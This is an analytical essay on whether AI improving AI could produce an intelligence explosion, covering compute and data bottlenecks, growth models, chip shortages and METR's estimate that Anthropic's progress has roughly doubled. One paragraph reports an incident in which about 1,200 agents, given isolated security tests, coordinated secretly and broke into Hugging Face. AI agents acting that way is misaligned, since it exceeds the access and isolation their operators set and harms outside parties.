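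The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls this split the empirical crux of the debate over whether the loop is feasible. Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the debate, because both use only 27 company-years of data and an assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect σ, but any change in it over the years would. Holding it fixed amounts to assuming that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate near zero "could be badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, whereas the assumed ratio of one to three implies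 25%.

The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89. That moves it from above 1 to below 1, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

The speed of each round depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can learn what they need from a run a thousandth of full size, the same chips support a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed advantage of this kind wouldn't remove the bottleneck, but AI systems doing the research could keep easing it if they kept getting better at learning from small runs. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, but accept that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

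AI companies could answer the question better than outsiders. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Small experiments are most useful when they uncover the improvements that matter in large models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

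Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing the model then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9, so their effects partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for inventions they didn't test, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

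They attribute most of the rest to two changes that are worth more in larger training runs:

- *A new kind of network.* From 2017, developers replaced LSTMs, which read text one piece at a time and carry along a running summary, with transformers, which can compare all the pieces of a passage directly. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much.
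- *A better balance between size and data.* Developers had been spending too much of their extra compute on larger networks and too little on more text. They corrected this after 2022.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for the training runs of 2023, these two changes make up 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest network had only 29 million adjustable connections, so this is a long extrapolation.

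If the gap between an LSTM and a transformer widens with compute, some of what looks like steady algorithmic discovery comes from growing compute budgets. A chart comparing the two at each year's typical budget would show algorithmic progress every year, even if nobody had invented anything since the transformer in 2017.

This matters for a loop that must run on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips.

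They reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they were planning large runs. Nobody had much reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed budget, and AI researchers limited to a fixed budget might find some. This is plausible, but there is little evidence about how many such methods exist.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also give some reason for optimism about small runs. They detected the transformer's growing advantage by training tiny networks of different sizes and comparing the trends, and an automated research team could screen new designs in the same way. But extrapolating from small runs can mislead. The earlier advice to favour larger networks, which was corrected in 2022, also came from extrapolating a trend, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models behind it.

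### What AI can practise

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Demonstrations by human experts will also become less useful if AI surpasses the experts. Developers have partly got round both problems with reinforcement learning, but some fields offer much faster and more reliable scores than others:

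| Field | How an AI can find out whether it succeeded | Rough wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Run a proof checker | Seconds to hours |
| Programming | Run automatic tests | Seconds to minutes |
| AI research | Train a small model and measure it | Minutes to days |
| Biology | Do a laboratory experiment | Days to months |
| Medicine | Treat patients and follow them up | Months to years |
| Business strategy | Try it and see what happens | Years, with no second try |

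A laboratory can run many experiments at once, but not if each one depends on the result of the last. Twenty experiments in a row take 100 minutes if each lasts five minutes, and 40 weeks if each lasts two weeks. Laboratory experiments also give noisier results than automatic tests, so an AI may need several experiments to learn what it could have learned from one automatic test.

A more efficient learner would need fewer results, but it still couldn't use reasoning alone to work out facts such as how a new drug affects the liver or what a particular company's customers will put up with. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says an explosion could also stall because existing training data leaves out much of what people know but never write down.

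It is less clear how much a shortage of data would slow the loop itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite the view that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering bad text out of a training set probably helps only once, but AI could keep producing new practice problems and may get better at designing them. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work suggesting that most past algorithms helped models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage would matter less. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* adds that such a slowdown could be good.

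### Acceleration in only a few fields

AI research is a field with quick feedback, so a lack of real-world data could limit the abilities AI gains without stopping AI from improving itself. Cunningham and colleagues model this by dividing AI's abilities into narrow ones, which help to find better algorithms, and broad ones, which the rest of the economy needs but which don't help with that search. Better algorithms may improve both at first, but they can help the broad ones less over time if those depend on experience the AI can't get.

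AI might then solve long-standing problems in mathematics one after another while remaining a mediocre manager. Chan and colleagues note that this would give people more time to adapt. But one of their examples of a narrow field is cyber security, where sudden progress could do a lot of damage.

Popular measures of AI progress could make a narrow acceleration look general. Suppose a system's chance of making a mistake in an hour of work falls from 1% to 0.1% and then to 0.01%. The average time between mistakes rises from 100 hours to 1,000 and then to 10,000, while the share of hours without a mistake rises only from 99% to 99.99%. If the system stopped making mistakes, the time between them would become infinite. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. It could in principle become infinite for a system that was perfectly reliable at one kind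 of computer task but learned slowly or never had an original idea.

### When one part of the work stays slow

Suppose that training a model has two necessary parts, and that their computing costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two parts and A is the overall efficiency, then:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose each of two parts uses 50 units of resources, for a total of 100. AI agents double the efficiency of one part every month but can't improve the other. The total falls to 75 units after one month, then to 62.5, 56.3 and 53.1. Overall efficiency rises by 33% in the first month, 20% in the second, 11% in the third and 6% in the fourth. The gains shrink because the part the agents are improving makes up less and less of the total, even though they still double its efficiency every month. The total can never fall below the 50 units used by the other part.

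This could produce the "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues expect. While the improving part is still a large share of the cost, each gain makes the next generation of AI noticeably better, and the loop may meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Once that share becomes small, the spurt ends unless AI learns to improve the other part too. So even an accurate measurement of acceleration in the first month wouldn't show that it will last.

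The same arithmetic, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, applies to people's working time. If people have to do 20% of the work, even infinitely fast AI makes research only five times faster. But each time AI takes over half of the remaining human work, this limit doubles, first to ten times and then to 20. The limit can therefore rise very quickly as the last human tasks disappear.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines two effects of better technology in one model. Each chip can do more AI research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The tasks are complements, meaning that doing more of some can't fully make up for a shortage of others. If the human share didn't shrink, greater efficiency would therefore eventually stop helping much.

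Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 economic model in which tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent explosive growth, provided that automation of both software and hardware research is fast enough. The model shows what could happen in principle, but nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation, or for how long. Judging which projects are worth doing is a reasonable candidate, given how badly current models did when tested on it.

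### The shortest possible round

Even if AI did every task, each round of improvement would take time. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, examines how this generation time affects growth. It starts with the howl from a microphone that is too close to its loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps, though the rise seems smooth, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone before the speaker can amplify it again. With the microphone 30 metres away, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, whereas a step in AI research can last months.

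Suppose that every round takes three months and squares the AI's capability, which starts at 2. It reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in the first year, and about 10^77 by the end of the second. This growth eventually overtakes any exponential, but it never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds fit into any period and each one adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum, even one second.

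For singular growth, Ord proves that two conditions are both necessary and together sufficient:

- *Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time.* He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about endless series of steps.
- *Capability must grow without bound.* The gains may get smaller, but their total must eventually pass any number you choose.

Some examples show how the two conditions work:

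| Length of successive rounds | Gain in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | Capability squares | Never infinite |
| 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on | Capability squares | Never infinite |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on | 1 point | Infinite at month 24 |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on | 10, 5, 2.5 points and so on | Never gains more than 20 points |

In the second row, the rounds shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total time rises without limit. A thousand rounds take 7.5 years and a million take 14.4 years. In the third row, each round takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 24 months, and a gain of one point per round is enough for capability to grow without limit in that time. The last row has the same timing, but capability stays limited because the gains run out.

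A singularity requires both conditions, however easily one of them is met. If the length of round n is proportional to 1/n, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. If the length is proportional to 1/n^1.01, a gain of just 1/n points in round n is enough for a singularity. The difference between these two round lengths is far too small to measure in practice.

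Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements, such as changes to the program that gives a model its instructions and tools, already take only seconds. But these cover a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and they would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technique could take decades.

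In one course he thinks likely, progress is exponential while people do the research, then speeds up as AI takes over and rounds become shorter. Once rounds can't get any shorter, progress settles into much faster exponential growth, then levels off as it nears a ceiling. The ceiling might come from the available chips, the training data or the neural network approach itself, so the explosion could end far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows.

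The slowest step is currently probably training a new model from scratch, which can take three months or more. If a company also spends a month preparing each run and a month checking the result, a round with three months of training takes five months. Even if AI eliminated the preparation and checking time, the round would still take three months.

To shorten each round further, the company has to shorten the training run. It can repeatedly improve an existing model with more training instead of starting over. It can also save time with more efficient methods. If a new method needs half as much computing, the company can train an equally good model in six weeks instead of three months. But it could also use the full three months to train a better model, and competition has usually pushed companies to do that. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much time either approach can save.

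Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report generation time because it matters so much. Growth rates alone can mislead. If an AI's measured ability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would stay finite forever, but under many existing models, those first three months would suggest that it was heading for a singularity.

### Whether the losses add up

Some sceptics accept that AI is helping to improve itself but expect the combined losses to prevent an explosion. François Chollet made this case in 2017 by pointing out that science already improves itself, because scientists build better instruments and software and use them to do more science. Yet progress has been roughly steady even though the number of scientists has grown enormously. He attributed this to bottlenecks, increasingly difficult problems and the effort of coordinating so many people.

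The history of science is a useful comparison, but an AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, the present pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The scientific workforce has never grown that fast, so its history provides little evidence about whether problems would get harder quickly enough to cancel out the growth.

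In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, predicts that friction will reduce the gains from each round and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. He still agrees that AI is automating engineering and will automate much of basic model research.

Agents are best at improving a single metric, but a leading model has to do well on many at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He remembers similar excitement about automated machine learning during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, and says it never changed his job.

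He also doubts that a company could direct 10,000 agents at one problem, because copies share the same ideas and someone has to assign their work. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can make good use of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He also expects people to keep control of the largest computing budgets, because no company is likely to hand billions of dollars' worth of chips to an AI working alone.

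The shortage of tasks is a problem only while people assign them. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents separate security tests to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking into a computer system is easier to divide up than open-ended research, but the incident shows that large groups of agents can organise themselves. Lambert's point that copies share the same ideas is harder to answer, since making more copies doesn't help. His point about budgets is a prediction about what companies will choose, and competition could lead them to choose differently.

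The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On that estimate, a 1% improvement in AI now leads to only another 0.1% to 0.2%, and all the later rounds together bring the total to no more than 1.25%. He also argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. He still expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology.

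His estimate is much more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues' main figures, on which the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger to reach the 15% threshold. It is close to what their method gives with the lower estimates of how much AI raises productivity. For example, if one more point on the capability index adds 3% to research effort, the loop would need to be five times stronger. Chan and colleagues, who think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold, cite the same economic model. So the two sides disagree more about how much today's AI contributes to research than about how the loop works.

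Naam also wrote in September that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which is a real acceleration but not a runaway one, and the company was adding chips at the same time. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. A fivefold shortfall would disappear if the loop's strength doubled little more than twice, and nobody has published measurements of how quickly that strength is growing.

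## Feedback through chips and money

Most of the calculations so far hold the supply of chips fixed. In practice companies keep buying chips, and AI can affect how good those chips are, how many the factories make and who can afford them. This adds three loops:

- *Chip design.* AI designs better chips for existing factories to make, and the next AI systems run on them.
- *Chip production.* AI helps to develop new manufacturing techniques and to plan and run factories.
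- *Revenue.* AI earns money, which buys more chips, which train and run better AI.

If software research stalls because it needs more experiments, these loops could supply the chips to run them. But each round takes longer than a round of software improvement because it depends on manufacturing and construction.

### How long one round takes

AI has already made small contributions to chip design. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that sped up Gemini's training, also found unnecessary parts in an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. But even if AI designed a whole chip overnight, a factory would still have to make it and somebody would have to install it. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, brings out a new generation about once a year, so a year is a reasonable guess at the length of one round of this feedback.

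Expanding production is slower. New plants for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, reach full output three years after the decision to build them, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026). The world's stock of AI computing power currently doubles every seven months, and at that pace it would grow about 35-fold in those three years. A new chip-making technique could take decades.

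The revenue loop can be quicker. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* imagines a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human professional. If it earns $20 an hour, it can pay for ten such chips. That return would shrink as more chips competed for the work and drove down its price, but while it lasted, growth would be limited mainly by the supply of chips rather than by money. A company can complete a round of reinvestment within months if chips and a building with enough electricity are available, but it may take years if they have to be built first.

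### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff worked out in 1985 what might happen if AI did the research behind cheaper computing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simplified version. Suppose that computers double in speed in two years and that AI does all the research needed for this. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on:

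2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Computing speed in the model becomes infinite after four years. Hans Moravec later found that the speed doesn't have to double each round for this to happen. If the machines of generation n are n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years.

The original model is more gradual, because somebody has to buy the machines. Solomonoff used two equations:

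yearly growth in c = R × x

yearly growth rate of x = k × c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The constant k is chosen so that the human community alone would double x every four years. R is yearly spending, and an R of 0.1 means that a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community.

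With an R of 0.1, c becomes infinite after about 11 years. Ten times the spending shortens this to less than five years, and a tenth of the spending lengthens it to a little over 21 years. A hundredfold difference in spending therefore changes the time by less than a factor of five. Most of the machines arrive late in the process, when they have become very cheap.

The four-year version leaves out several things that would slow it down:

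- *Harder research.* It assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.1 years and so on, and the total is eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much work, every doubling lasts two years and nothing speeds up.
- *Capital.* Each generation of chips has needed more investment as well as more researchers. The four-year version has no costs at all, and Solomonoff's equations include the price of the machines but not the cost of developing better ones.
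- *Physical limits.* Solomonoff noted that computing had kept getting cheaper only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He could see several more coming, but beyond those he had only "faith based on performance of the past".
- *Manufacturing time.* Suppose that no doubling can take less than six months. Computers would then double in speed 16 times in ten years and become about 65,000 times faster, compared with 32 times faster at the old pace.

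### When several loops combine

Solomonoff's model has one feedback loop, but better software, better chips and a richer economy all help one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the combined feedback outweighs the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. This can happen even if every loop would fade on its own, so an r below 1 for software doesn't rule out an explosion.

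An example with two sectors and made-up numbers shows how. The table gives the effect of a 1% improvement on the amount of progress a sector makes in a year:

| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress in software | +0.8% | +0.2% |
| Yearly progress in chips | +0.45% | +0.8% |

When software is 1% better, it has to gain 1% more each year just to keep growing by the same percentage. If chips stay the same, it gains only 0.8% more, so its growth slows. Chips have the same problem if software stays the same. But suppose software improves by 2% while chips improve by 3%:

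- Yearly progress in software rises by 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 3% = 2.2%.
- Yearly progress in chips rises by 0.45 × 2% + 0.8 × 3% = 3.3%.

Both figures are higher than steady growth requires, so both sectors speed up.

The four numbers in the table form a *feedback matrix*. It turns gains of 2% and 3% into 2.2% and 3.3%, multiplying both by 1.1. That factor is the matrix's *dominant eigenvalue*, and growth is explosive when this eigenvalue exceeds 1. With more sectors, the matrix is larger but the condition is the same.

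When two sectors would each slow down alone, their combined growth is explosive if the product of the two effects that cross between them is larger than the product of the amounts by which each sector falls short of 1 on its own. Here the first product is 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 and the second is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so growth is explosive. If better software did nothing for chips, the first product would be zero, and growth would slow however much better chips helped software.

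Cunningham and colleagues apply the same condition to an economy in which output pays for chips and data. One route they identify needs no new algorithms. AI raises output, the extra output pays for more training compute, and the extra compute produces better AI. In principle, this loop alone could sustain an acceleration.

The eigenvalue determines whether growth accelerates, but an eigenvalue only slightly above 1 may make little difference for a long time. Suppose everything in the loop is growing by 20% a year. With an eigenvalue of 1.1, the growth rate takes 25 years to double and 50 years to become infinite. With an eigenvalue of 1.5, it takes five years to double and ten to become infinite.

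### What the calibration finds

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of a paper by Davidson, Halperin and two colleagues, estimates how much automation would be enough. (One of the four, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute but did this research at the University of Virginia.) The calculation requires only the share of income that goes to workers, estimates of how quickly returns to research diminish in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs.

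If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, automating 13% would make growth explosive, and automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Chip research matters most because its returns have diminished much more slowly than those of other sectors. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. In a separate simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

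The threshold is so low partly because automation lets an economy accumulate labor as well as machines. If a country buys more machines but the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less to output than the last. Once AI can do some of the workers' tasks, buying chips also adds labor.

The 13% also depends on the model's generous assumption that human work never becomes a firm limit on output. If labour were the only input, a million times as much AI work on 13% of the tasks would multiply output by six (1,000,000^0.13 ≈ 6), and more AI work would raise it further. In a real business, the other 87% of the work might stop output from growing long before then. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important. Fast enough automation could still overcome them, but its speed would then matter as much as the share of tasks already automated.

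The six-year figure also seems too short to me because it would require ever shorter rounds, and six years is just long enough to bring two packaging plants to full output, one after the other. A very large acceleration within six years is still possible, especially in software, but the chip sector could complete only a few rounds.

There is also little sign so far that AI has had much effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. They may underestimate AI's future effects, but their answers suggest that the economic part of the loop is still weak outside the AI industry.

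### Shortages and cancelled projects in 2026

The supply of chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and demand is growing faster. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is short of both manufacturing and packaging capacity. In July, its chairman told investors that capacity for its main packaging process was "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the shortage continued in September and also affected TSMC's two most advanced chip-making processes.

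TSMC is expanding its packaging output, which may reach at least 200,000 wafers (the discs on which factories make chips) a month in 2027, but its equipment suppliers need at least seven to nine months to deliver (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). Better chips also worsen the shortage in one respect. Larger chips with more memory attached take longer to package and test, so each machine finishes fewer per hour, HardverFokusz.hu reports. Memory is also scarce, and the computer maker Dell expects a severe shortage until 2027.

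Finished chips need a data centre with a large supply of electricity, which often requires a new grid connection. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that shortages of skilled workers and equipment now threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies. Developers have responded by becoming more flexible and using technologies they once considered too unwieldy.

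Many American towns don't want data centers. In the first quarter of 2026, local groups blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, as many projects as in all of 2025, according to Stan's *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (2026), which counts 833 such groups in 49 states. They blocked or delayed another 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). In the third quarter, cancellations doubled and developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

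These totals overstate the computing power lost, because a delayed project may still go ahead and a developer can move a blocked one to another town. For the same first quarter, Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 projects that developers cancelled because of local opposition. Still, a year's delay is serious for a loop whose computing power currently doubles every seven months.

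AI can help with some of these problems. It could, for example, find ways to package more chips with the same machines or help a data centre use less power when the grid is under strain, but it has much less influence over a town council's vote.

### Whether the economy can keep paying

Even if factories and power companies kept up, somebody would have to pay for the chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the world spends 1% of its economic output on AI computing this year. If the amount of computing power bought grows 3.3-fold a year and a dollar buys twice as much every two years, spending has to grow about 2.3-fold a year. It would pass today's entire world output in less than six years. If AI improved chip design so much that a dollar bought twice as much every year, spending would still pass that level in a little over nine years.

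Cunningham and colleagues call this worry "running out of GDP". Computing power can't keep growing at its present rate for long unless chips become cheaper much faster or AI makes the economy much larger. Otherwise, AI progress will have to depend more on better software.

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, nearly as fast as the stock of chips. But investors still fund most of the companies' spending, so budgets depend more on what investors expect AI to earn than on what it earns now. This lets companies buy chips years before the revenue arrives. But if AI disappointed investors for a year or two, companies would buy fewer chips, their models would improve more slowly, and investors would have even less reason to fund the next round.

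## How much AI is speeding up AI companies now

Investors' expectations of AI companies depend partly on how fast the companies' models are improving and how much of that speed comes from AI itself. Outsiders usually have to rely on the companies' own statements about both. The main exception is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in as much time as about two and a half full-time people. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they did not ask to try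 the unreleased models.

METR measured the pace of progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, the company made about as much progress on this index as in the previous two years.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only possible errors in each model's score. METR also had to make an assumption about how difficulty varies among the test questions. Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to such tests than other developers'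 models.

Anthropic's unreleased models strengthen the evidence that progress has accelerated. The public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newer internal models don't fit that explanation, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. There could still have been a jump combined with a smaller increase in pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both and found that progress after the jump was 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before it.

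Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have sped up less.

METR also tried to work out what caused the acceleration, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the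 speed-up came from AI.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions and indicate where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

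The index scores are public enough for outsiders like dprkay to try other trend lines, but the reasons for the 80% figure are mostly hidden, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also reported finding no bottlenecks, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding Anthropic back. Anthropic redacted that analysis too, so outsiders can't check how hard METR looked or what it would have counted as a bottleneck.

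The report's timing has also drawn criticism, because it came out about two weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, warns that a company about to do this benefits from appearing to accelerate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. These are good reasons to want the missing evidence, but Anthropic's own public statements had made the acceleration look smaller. Brinsa reports that the company wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

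Anthropic had a reason to be careful about claiming a twofold speedup. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public document understated the acceleration overall. Since Anthropic had reasons both to exaggerate its speed and to understate it, we can't correct for its incentives simply by lowering the estimate.

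### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, its uplift to researchers must be much larger than twofold. The argument has four steps:

1. *AI has doubled overall progress.* This assumes that METR's central estimate is right and that AI caused nearly all of the increase.
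2. *Algorithms are improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before.* Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each used to add 10 points a year to a model's score. If the total doubles from 20 to 40 while compute still adds 10, algorithms have to add 30, which is three times as many as before. This assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate.
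3. *Researchers are getting 4 to 9 times as much done.* Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that progress depends on the square root of labour. Tripling the progress then takes nine times the labour.
4. *The uplift today may be about tenfold.* Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows about as fast as it always did. AI therefore has to contribute more and more just to maintain the doubled pace. This assumes that ideas become harder to find quickly enough to matter within months.

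A tenfold uplift here is like giving every researcher ten days of work time per calendar day. That would help more than hiring ten times as many people, because they would get in each other's way.

Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and small changes to the first step show why. The table below applies the second and third steps to several values from METR's plausible range, with compute and algorithms contributing equally at the start:

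| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

If the pace has risen by 1.9 times but AI caused only 80% of the increase, the uplift needed falls from nearly 8 to about 6. The fourth step would raise all of these figures by an amount nobody has measured.

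The third step depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Cotra's square root corresponds to an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. To triple algorithmic progress, researchers would need six times the labour if σ were 2 and about ten times if it were 0.9. If σ were 0.5, no amount of extra labour would be enough. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, either chips limit research less than the most pessimistic estimates imply, or AI is also helping researchers learn more from each experiment.

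Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift fits well with Anthropic staff's estimate that the best internal model makes them about 12 times as fast. But that estimate comes from informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

People who report how much AI speeds up their work have to guess how much they would have done without it, and they can guess wrong. METR ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025 in which experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

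That trial is out of date, since the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's and many programmers had little practice with them. It is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

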